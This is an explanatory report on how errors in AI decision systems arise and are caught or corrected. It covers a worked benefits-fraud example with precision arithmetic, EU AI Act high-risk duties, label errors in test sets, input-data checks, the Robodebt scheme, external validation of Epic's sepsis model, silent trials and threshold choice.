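# Preventing and correcting wrong AI outputs: data quality, bias, human oversight and redress

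## What a wrong output is and where it can be stopped

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and returns an output, which may be a label on a medical scan, a score for a job applicant, a paragraph of text or a command to another program. A wrong output is one that does not fit the facts or the task. Every AI system in practical use produces some wrong outputs, and the people responsible for it can make them rarer or limit the harm that each one does. This work usually falls to both the organisation that develops the system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer). When a government department buys fraud-detection software, the software company is the provider and the department is the deployer.

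An invented case shows where a wrong output can be stopped. A benefits agency uses an AI system to screen claims for fraud. A cleaner with irregular hours makes an honest claim for housing benefit, and the system flags it as suspicious.

### From the record to the correction

The error starts in the tax data that the agency imports, which show double the cleaner's usual income for March because her employer paid two months' wages together. No model can detect from those data alone that her pay has not changed. The agency can stop the error at this stage by comparing the tax data with a payslip or by changing how it imports late payments. Changing the import also protects every other claimant whose employer pays late.

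The model then gives each record a score for the likelihood of fraud, using a statistical rule that the provider fitted to past claims. The score can be wrong even when the record is accurate. If irregular income was common among past fraudsters, the model will give high scores to people with irregular incomes, such as cleaners and waiters, whether or not they cheat. The provider can discover this by testing the model on claims whose outcome investigators already know.

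A score becomes a flag only when it crosses a threshold that someone chose. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. The provider can also build in abstention, where the system does not score a record it is likely to get wrong and passes the claim to a person instead.

Then a case handler opens the file. His work counts as human review because he can drop the flag before it takes effect. One call to the employer would settle the matter, but he might not make it. Forty other claims are waiting, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Or he might check conscientiously, but against the same tax data, and find that the flag looks right. He needs independent evidence, meaning evidence whose errors do not come from the same source as the system's.

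The handler suspends the payments. Until then, the mistake has not harmed the cleaner, except perhaps by causing some delay. Even at this point, the agency could have asked for payslips while it continued the payments.

Correction comes last. The cleaner objects, another official reads her payslips, and the agency restores the benefit and pays the arrears. This repairs only one case. The import fault will have affected other people, many of whom never object, and the agency will find them only by searching its past decisions.

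Stopping an error early is generally cheaper, but later checks are still needed. Only the cleaner and her employer knew about the double payment, and the agency didn't find out until she told it at the very end.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The system flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
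|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The 495 honest claims that the system flagged are false positives, and the 10 fraudulent claims that it missed are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 90 out of 585, or 15.4%.

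People often confuse the last two. A sales brochure that advertises "90% detection" gives the sensitivity, and a case handler who reads it may conclude that nine flags in ten are right. In fact more than five in six are wrong. The reason is that honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so that a small share of the honest claims is still a much larger number than nearly all of the fraudulent ones. In general:

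precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the system flags, which is 5% in the example. With the agency's figures, the formula gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), the same 15.4%. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same system would have a precision of 67%. A provider's precision figure is therefore of little use to the agency unless fraud is about as common among the agency's claims as it was in the provider's test.

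The formula also shows that flagging fewer honest claims would raise precision more than catching more fraud. If the system caught every fraudulent claim, precision would rise to only 16.8%. If it flagged 1% of honest claims instead of 5%, precision would rise to 47.6%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all claims the system sorts correctly, is close to useless here. The system scores 95%, which is lower than the 99% it would score if it never flagged anything.

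The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that a claim is fraudulent from 1% to about 15%. That increase justifies looking at the claim, but it is a poor reason to stop paying it.

### When the output is text or an action

These measures suit classification, where each case has a right answer and the system picks from a short list. Text is harder to score. Suppose the agency also uses a language model, a system that generates text, to write its letters. One letter may contain a dozen statements, all correct except the deadline for appeals. Someone has to split the letter into separate statements before counting the errors. The wrong deadline reads as fluently as the right one would. A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Models produce hallucinations partly because their training can reward a plausible guess over an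 answer that expresses uncertainty.

AI agents can also make errors of action. An agent is a system, nowadays usually a language model, that can use tools, which are functions for sending messages, editing files, changing a database or moving money. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, a failure that would be a correctable misstatement in a chatbot becomes an unrecoverable change once the model has tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a hallucination can turn into a wrong tool call and then influence the steps that follow. Suppose an agent at the agency misreads a letter and changes the cleaner's address. It then sends a request for payslips to the wrong address, records that she did not reply, and closes her claim. Each later step is reasonable given the one before, and each takes effect directly, without the case handler who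 appears in the chain above.

Much of what AI agents do changes nothing or can be reversed without harm, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a description of agents in general. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how far someone can undo a successful call. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers calls that only read, and 115 of the other 203 in the class that is hardest to undo. These labels are drafts and rather uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest put the tool in a class that is harder to undo.

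Researchers who grade agents' mistakes have started to treat irreversibility separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to read records of agents at work and score each error from 0 to 10. Its list of error types includes irreversible changes to data, alongside faulty reasoning and failed tasks.

### Fewer errors, or less harm from each

Suppose the agency suspends payment on every flag, and each wrongly flagged claimant waits six weeks for a correction. The 495 false positives add up to 2,970 weeks without benefit. A model with half as many false positives would cut this to about 1,485 weeks, and so would an appeals office that worked twice as fast.

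The totals match, but the two measures protect different people. The better model spares half of the claimants from the error altogether. The faster office helps only those who appeal, and it does nothing for a tenant whose rent was due in the second week. An organisation can therefore rely on correction only to the extent that it returns people to the position they were in before the error.

Correcting a wrong output often does not restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi wrote these conditions for software, but they also apply to the suspended benefit. The agency meets the first because it knows what it used to pay. It may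 meet the second, if the handler can lift the suspension himself. It fails the third once the landlord acts on the missed rent. Paying the missed benefit then only compensates the claimant, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action that allows for compensation can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

Even a technically perfect reversal can do damage. In their file experiments, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a document, let a second writer change it, and then restored the copy from before the agent's edit, which erased the second writer's work. A benefits agency that rolled its database back to last Monday would likewise lose every legitimate change made since.

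*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. But these checks interrupt people. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval policy of this kind to 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack, and found that it would have interrupted a person 1,904 times, or about one and a half times per run. A simpler policy that only distinguished reading from writing would have interrupted someone 1,895 times, so the finer distinctions did not reduce interruptions.

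### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires many of these measures for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk because its use is on a list covering eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the rules for that product require third-party assessment. *High-risk AI systems*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the laws on toys and medical devices as examples.

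The benefits agency falls under the list. *Annex III*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The annex's exception for detecting financial fraud belongs to the entry on credit scoring, so it does not apply to a benefits agency. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe almost exactly the invented case, a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and leaves the decision to a case handler. The Commission counts it as high-risk because the flag determines which claims face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the category. A tool that only translates applications can qualify for an exemption.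 The guidelines are still a draft, so details may change.

The Act allows high-risk systems and bans a separate, shorter list of practices, such as social scoring. The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for regulated products, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the timetable, the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards and were still developing the rest.

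The rules apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A fraud-screening tool that the agency installed in 2025 could therefore run until August 2030 before it had to meet the high-risk duties.

The Act also takes reversibility into account. Under *Article 7*, also in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the factors the Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the list include how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. For systems in the category, *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then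 to control those it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the provider must review the risks throughout the system's life.

The agency has to make a similar judgement several times about whether to deploy the system. Before buying, it can ask only whether the task suits this kind of system. After testing, it knows that about 85% of flags will be wrong, which may be tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call but is hard to defend if a flag stops the rent. A trial with case handlers then shows how many honest people would lose money, which is the figure that matters most to claimants. If the handlers clear 450 of the 495 false positives before any payment stops, 45 honest people lose money; if they clear only 100, 395 do. After launch, the agency has to decide again if successful appeals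 expose a fault that the tests missed, or if drift, a change in the incoming data or in the world, makes the system less accurate.

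## Checking the data that goes in

The provider builds and tests an AI system with past cases, and the deployer later feeds it new records to score. A mistake in the past cases can affect every output, while a mistake in a new record usually affects one person. However, a faulty import like the one that doubled the cleaner's March income can affect thousands of people.

### Wrong labels in past cases

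Most classification systems learn from examples that carry a label, the answer that someone recorded as right. For the benefits agency, the examples are past claims that investigators marked as fraudulent or honest. Some labels are wrong. Wrong labels in the training data push the model towards false patterns, and wrong labels in the test data distort its score, so the provider no longer knows how good the model is.

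Standard test sets contain wrong labels, though for years researchers mostly assumed the labels were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used sets and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. To avoid reviewing every item, they had models predict the labels of items the models had not been trained on, and flagged those where the predictions most strongly favoured a different label. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they judged only a sample. About half of the items they judged had wrong labels.

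A search of this kind misses any wrong label that the model also predicts. It found errors in 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the same 50,000 images from scratch and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. Some of the difference may come from their revised definitions of the classes.

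Volkov and colleagues had to revise their labelling guidelines midway and send annotators back over finished images because new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They had expected trained annotators with good written guidelines to get the labels right in one pass. An agency that labels claims will meet similar questions, such as whether a late report of income counts as fraud, and should plan for a second pass. It will still need one if a language model does the labelling. On difficult images where a model disagreed with the annotators, they accepted or added its answer about half the time and rightly rejected it the other half.

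Wrong labels in test data can make a model seem less accurate than it is. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two data sets that test whether language models can translate English sentences into formal logic. It reports errors in about 42% of the items in each, and the measured accuracy of leading models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points after the errors were corrected.

Wrong labels can also make a bad model look good. Suppose 100 of the agency's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and investigators wrongly labelled 1% of the honest ones, 99 claims, as fraud. A test using these labels would count 199 fraudulent claims. If the investigators' mistakes are random, the system flags about 5 of the 99 along with 90 real frauds, and its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 48%. But if the investigators wrongly suspected people with irregular incomes, and the system also gives those people high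 scores, it may flag all 99. Its measured sensitivity would then be 95% and its measured precision 32%, although the true figures are still 90% and 15%.

The size of the distortion depends on the base rate. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same 1% rate of random mistakes would lower measured sensitivity only to 83%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found a similar dependence in simulated tests of medical diagnostic models against labels written by language models.

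### Finding the wrong labels

Rechecking every label is expensive, so it makes sense to start with the suspicious ones, such as the labels of cases that good models keep getting wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. Where the new labels of Volkov and colleagues gave a clear verdict, 61% of these images had a wrong original label, against 11% of the whole set. A provider that uses such "hard" cases as a tougher test will mostly be testing against wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related sign, that stronger models get an item wrong more often than weaker ones do. Of the 200 items it ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels.

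The recheck can introduce its own bias. If people review only the labels that models dispute, nearly every correction will raise the models' scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a more careful routine, developed for a test of word meanings, in which models pick out the disputed items and independent experts decide them under a rule fixed in advance. It also suggests rechecking a random sample of undisputed items. Suppose the agency's experts recheck 300 of 9,500 undisputed labels and find 6 wrong. About 190 of the 9,500 labels are probably wrong, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 410.

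### Missing groups, old cases and unknown origins

Relabelling cannot add cases that nobody collected. The agency knows the true outcome only for claims that someone investigated. If the provider counts all the others as honest, undetected fraud is labelled honest. If the provider leaves them out, the data consist mainly of claims from the kinds of people investigators used to suspect. The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims, though this takes staff time and bothers some honest people.

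The provider should also compare the data with current claimants. If food couriers make up 8% of claimants but only 0.5% of test claims, the provider can learn almost nothing from the test about how the system treats couriers. The choice of annotators can also leave gaps. The annotators who worked for Volkov and colleagues all had a European background and had to learn from online material what some objects were, such as the abaya, a robe worn by some Muslim women.

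Labels on old cases can become wrong when the rules change. Suppose investigators correctly recorded that a claimant was overpaid housing benefit in 2022, and the government raised the income limit in 2024. She might be fully entitled under today's rules, but a model that learns from her case will flag people like her. The provider has to relabel such cases or drop them.

Checking data requires a record of where they came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes lineage, the record of what happened to the data, from provenance, which also covers who created them and with what rights. In its worked example, the lineage record for a heart data set shows that the "clean" table was made by filling in missing values in a raw one, so a later user can tell that six of the figures were never observed. A datasheet, a standard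 description that accompanies a data set, should state who collected the data, when, from whom, who labelled them and what is missing. A deployer should ask for it before buying. Records of origin also help people trace an error to other data sets that may have copied it.

### Five checks on each new record

Once the system is in use, each record should go through five checks before the model scores it. The simplest checks come first, since matching a record to a person is pointless if the date of birth is garbled.

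Format and range checks catch impossible values, such as a negative wage or an income in cents where the system expects whole units. Staff can write these rules in validation software, such as that an age must lie between 0 and 120, and the software runs them on every batch. The cleaner's doubled income would pass these checks because plenty of people earn that much in a month. A rule that compares neighbouring months would be more likely to catch it, since a month with a double payment usually falls next to a month with none.

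The next check is for completeness. The system must distinguish a missing value from a zero. If the import writes 0 whenever an employer has not yet reported, a working claimant appears to have no income. Staff should also check each batch as a whole. If the share of records without an employer jumps from 2% to 20% overnight, the import has probably broken, and they should stop the batch rather than deal with the records one by one.

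The third check is the age of the data, counted from the day the fact was true. A file that arrived this morning may contain an address from 2021. The age limit should differ by field, because a date of birth does not go out of date, but a wage figure may be useless after a month for someone with irregular hours.

Then the agency has to check that the record belongs to the right person. Matching on name and date of birth can join two people who share both, and it can miss one person who appears under a maiden name and a married name. If matching attaches someone else's tax record to 0.5% of the 10,000 claimants, 50 people have a stranger's income on file, half as many as commit fraud. A stricter rule produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. For a fraud check, missed matches are usually less harmful, because a person can resolve them before anything happens to the claimant. The agency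 also has to match employers, because the system may count one job as two if an employer appears under both its legal name and its trading name.

The last check is whether the record resembles the cases the provider tested the system on. The provider can store the values and combinations in the test data, and the software can measure how far a new record is from the nearest of them. A courier with forty small payments a month may pass the other four checks and still be unlike anyone in the test data, in which case the system's measured error rates do not apply to him.

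How to handle a failed record depends on whether anyone can know the right value. The agency should reject a record when the sender can supply a correct one, as with a corrupted file. It can repair a record automatically when only one correction is possible, such as when the day and month are swapped and the day is above 12, but it should keep the original value alongside the new one. Any other failed record should go to a person who can ask the claimant or the employer. The agency must not reject a claim because it has rejected a record, and payments should continue in the meantime. Filling a gap with an average may be acceptable when a provider trains a model on thousands of cases, but an average is a poor basis for a decision about one person.

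### Robodebt

Australia's scheme commonly known as Robodebt filled such a gap with averages on a large scale. According to Services Australia, the government's benefits agency, it began as a pilot in 2015 and ran in various forms until late 2019. It used a fixed calculation rather than a trained model. The Department of Human Services compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported while on benefit. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, although benefit entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

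Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and receives unemployment benefit for the next 13. The employer's return correctly gives 26,000 dollars for the year. Averaging turns this into 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. The table uses the rates that applied from September 2017 to a single adult without children, as listed in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September*. Each dollar of income above 104 dollars a fortnight reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above 254 dollars reduced it by 60 cents.

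| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | none claimed | $538.80 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | none claimed | $16.20 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to 6,793.80 dollars, and a 10% penalty could bring it to about 7,473. Averaging understates the person's income in the first half of the year by as much as it overstates it in the second, but the person claimed nothing in the first half, so only the overstatement affects the debt.

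Deanna Amato's case followed this pattern. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then received a student benefit, and the department averaged her wages over the whole year. In 2019 she brought the test case that led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Few of the people it covered had steady incomes. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analysed the government's own data, and ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* summarises his report for the later inquiry. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year, as did about 5% of those on unemployment or student benefits and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.

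In 2023 a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces its main findings. The scheme began with 866,857 discrepancies between tax and benefit records. In earlier years, staff had reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, contacting the recipient or the employer before deciding whether a debt existed. Robodebt treated the tax figure as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes with evidence from five years before. The pilot had indicated that about 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

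A whistle-blower reported in 2017 that the system sometimes counted income twice because it misidentified employers, and that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already sent in.

Officials knew of the central fault before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the inquiry's finding that the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging was unlawful, and that the cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. The Commission itself found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and let it continue.

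The Australian government repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. Including the class actions that followed, the Robodebt scheme has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Better record checks would have caught the duplicated employers but not the averaging, because a correct annual total can pass all five checks and still be unsuitable for a decision that depends on fortnightly income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies document the assumptions behind such measures and the sources of their data. For Robodebt, that would have meant writing down "we assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight", which the department could have tested on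 its own records.

### Documents that feed a language model

The language model that writes the agency's letters may use retrieval, in which software searches a document store for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with its instructions. Those passages need the same checks as other input data.

Suppose the deadline for appeals changes from 30 days to 60, but an old leaflet stays in the document store. The model may copy the 30-day deadline accurately into a letter. A check that compares the letter with the leaflet will find no mistake, because the leaflet is wrong.

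Darapaneni and colleagues adapt the usual measures of data quality to this setting. Completeness means that the store covers what the task requires and that the software has not missed any documents unnoticed during indexing. Timeliness means that the search index is updated soon after an original changes. Duplicates distort the search, since ten copies of the old leaflet can crowd out the single copy of the new one. Identity also matters, because a passage from another claimant's file would make the letter wrong and disclose private information. After each rule change, the agency can test the store by asking a question whose answer has changed and checking which version comes back.

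### Article 10 and the data quality standards

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative of the cases it will handle, and as accurate and complete as the provider can make them. They must also suit the place and setting where the deployer will use the system, so data on claimants in one country may not be suitable for a system used in another. The Act sets no maximum error rate, which leaves the provider to justify its own.

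The article also lists what the provider's data practices must cover, including the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, possible biases, gaps, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Robodebt's designers got such an assumption wrong, although a fixed calculation like theirs might fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs. For high-risk systems that involve no training, Article 10 applies only to the testing data.

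Other articles cover the records a system receives in use. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to specify the input data where appropriate, and Article 26 makes deployers responsible for ensuring that the input data they control is relevant and representative. The agency should therefore ask the provider for a written specification of each field and turn it into the checks described above.

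General data standards can help with these checks. ISO 8000 defines quality as conformity to stated requirements, so the same data can pass for one use and fail for another. For example, an annual income figure is suitable for calculating tax but not fortnightly benefits. ISO/IEC 25012 lists fifteen characteristics, such as accuracy, completeness and currentness, and can serve as a checklist. The DAMA-DMBOK, a handbook for data managers, describes how to organise the work. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that none of the three was written for training data. The newer ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data for machine learning directly.

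### What clean data cannot fix

If faulty records cause 60 of the agency's 495 false positives and the agency corrects all of them, precision rises only from 15.4% to 17.1%. The other 435 people have accurate records that happen to look like those of fraudsters, so correcting errors in the data will not remove these false positives. It also will not help if the provider chose a misleading target to predict, or if the law does not allow the decision.

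## Testing how often the system is wrong

A system built on clean data can still produce wrong outputs. The only way to learn how many is to run it on cases whose true outcome is known and count the errors. Providers do this before they sell a system, but their figures come from their own test cases, so a deployer needs local validation, a test on cases from the place where it will use the system. A regulator's approval does not replace this test. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised.

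### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

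The usual measure for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but its model scored 0.63 in the Michigan test. The model sent alerts for 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

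Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had labeled sepsis cases. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues that counted only predictions made before treatment. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

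In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. This time the AUC, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But most alerts were still false, with precision between 13% and 26% when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the old version.

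### Fixing the question

The agency should write down what it is testing before anyone sees a result. It has to decide whether "fraud" covers any overpayment or only deliberate deception, and whether one case is a claim, a person or a monthly score. It also needs a time limit for counting a flag as correct, since fraud committed in November hardly justifies a flag raised the previous March.

The definition of sepsis alone can change the system's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 visits to one group of hospitals and compared its scores with three established definitions. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

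The choice of what to count as one case can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one, when each stay was judged once by its highest score. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when the scores were judged hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

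The same thing would happen if the benefits agency scored every claim each month. If the monthly false positive rate were 5% and the flags fell at random, the system would wrongly flag 46% of honest claimants at least once a year. In practice it would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, so it would flag fewer people overall but some of them many times.

### Drawing the cases and establishing the answers

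The test cases should be a random sample or an unbroken series of recent claims made to the agency itself. Leaving out difficult cases makes the system look more accurate than it is. For example, Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the second version of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded the patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and the published AUC does not cover them.

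The investigators who determine which claims are fraudulent should not see the system's scores, because a high score could sway them. They also need independent evidence, such as a payslip. They have to examine some unflagged claims as well, because otherwise the agency cannot learn how much fraud the system misses.

Test leakage occurs when information about the test cases or their answers reaches the system in advance. The simplest example is a claim that appears in both the training data and the test data. An input can also reveal the answer if staff recorded it after they knew or suspected the outcome. A field that reads "referred to fraud unit" would do this, much like the antibiotics in the sepsis model. The agency can prevent most leakage by testing on claims that arrived after the provider finished training, and by blanking every field that would have been empty when the system had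 to make its prediction.

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system scores live cases while staff work as before, without seeing the scores. This tests the system on the data feed it will use and keeps its flags from influencing what investigators find. Once investigators can see the flags, they will look harder at flagged claims and find more fraud there, which makes the system seem more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their study, because doctors were already receiving the alerts. A silent test was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

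*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that appeared only in a silent trial. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on cases held back from the original data, but 0.50 in a silent trial in 2020, where it marked every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger and more of them had an obstructed right kidney, but adding age and side as inputs barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85.

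By then, Kwong and colleagues had used the new cases to fix the model, so they could no longer use those cases as an independent test. They ran a second silent trial on additional patients, and the model reached 0.91. An agency that sends its test results back to the provider for improvements will need fresh claims for the next test.

A silent trial has to last until the true outcomes are available. Silent trials of hospital models that predict when patients will deteriorate lasted between two weeks and ten months, averaging 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials and reports that relatively few describe checking the outputs against true answers established on site. Without that check, a silent trial shows little more than that the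 software runs. Even with it, a separate test is needed to find out how case handlers will respond to the flags.

### Choosing a threshold

After the silent trial, the agency has a score and a true answer for each test case, so it can calculate the results that any threshold would have produced. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the earlier figures, 90 frauds caught and 495 honest claims flagged, came from a threshold of 60.

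| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6.1% |
| 60 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 75 | 75 | 25 | 198 | 27.5% |
| 90 | 60 | 40 | 99 | 37.7% |

Most flagged claims are honest at every threshold in the table. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 catches 7 more frauds and flags 990 more honest claims, or about 141 for each extra fraud. Raising it from 60 to 75 misses 15 more frauds and spares 297 honest claimants, or about 20 for each fraud missed. Choosing between these trades is a judgement that depends on what a flag does to an honest claimant, how much money a missed fraud costs, and how many flags the handlers can check properly. If they can check only 300, the threshold has to be close to 75.

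Kwong and colleagues aimed for a sensitivity of 90% because a missed obstruction would do the most harm. Dutta and colleagues show that high sensitivity led to many false alerts in the sepsis model. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, but 11% of its alerts were correct, and it would have sent alerts for 21% of all visits. Lowering the sensitivity to 60% raised the share of correct alerts to 20%.

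A deployer should not copy a threshold from elsewhere. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. The health system with the threshold of 14 would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used 37.

Setting limits before seeing the results also helps. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" for each use of a model, which caps failures per 1,000 requests and counts a critical failure as six minor ones. The agency should then choose the threshold on one half of the test claims and measure the error rates on the other half. Otherwise it may pick a threshold that happens to suit the claims used to choose it.

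### How many cases are enough

If a system makes no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so a short test can rule out only high error rates. This limit, which statisticians call the rule of three, follows from the chance that a system with error rate *p* makes no errors in *n* cases, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, because a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases would still make no errors in such a test about one time in twenty. A single error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%.

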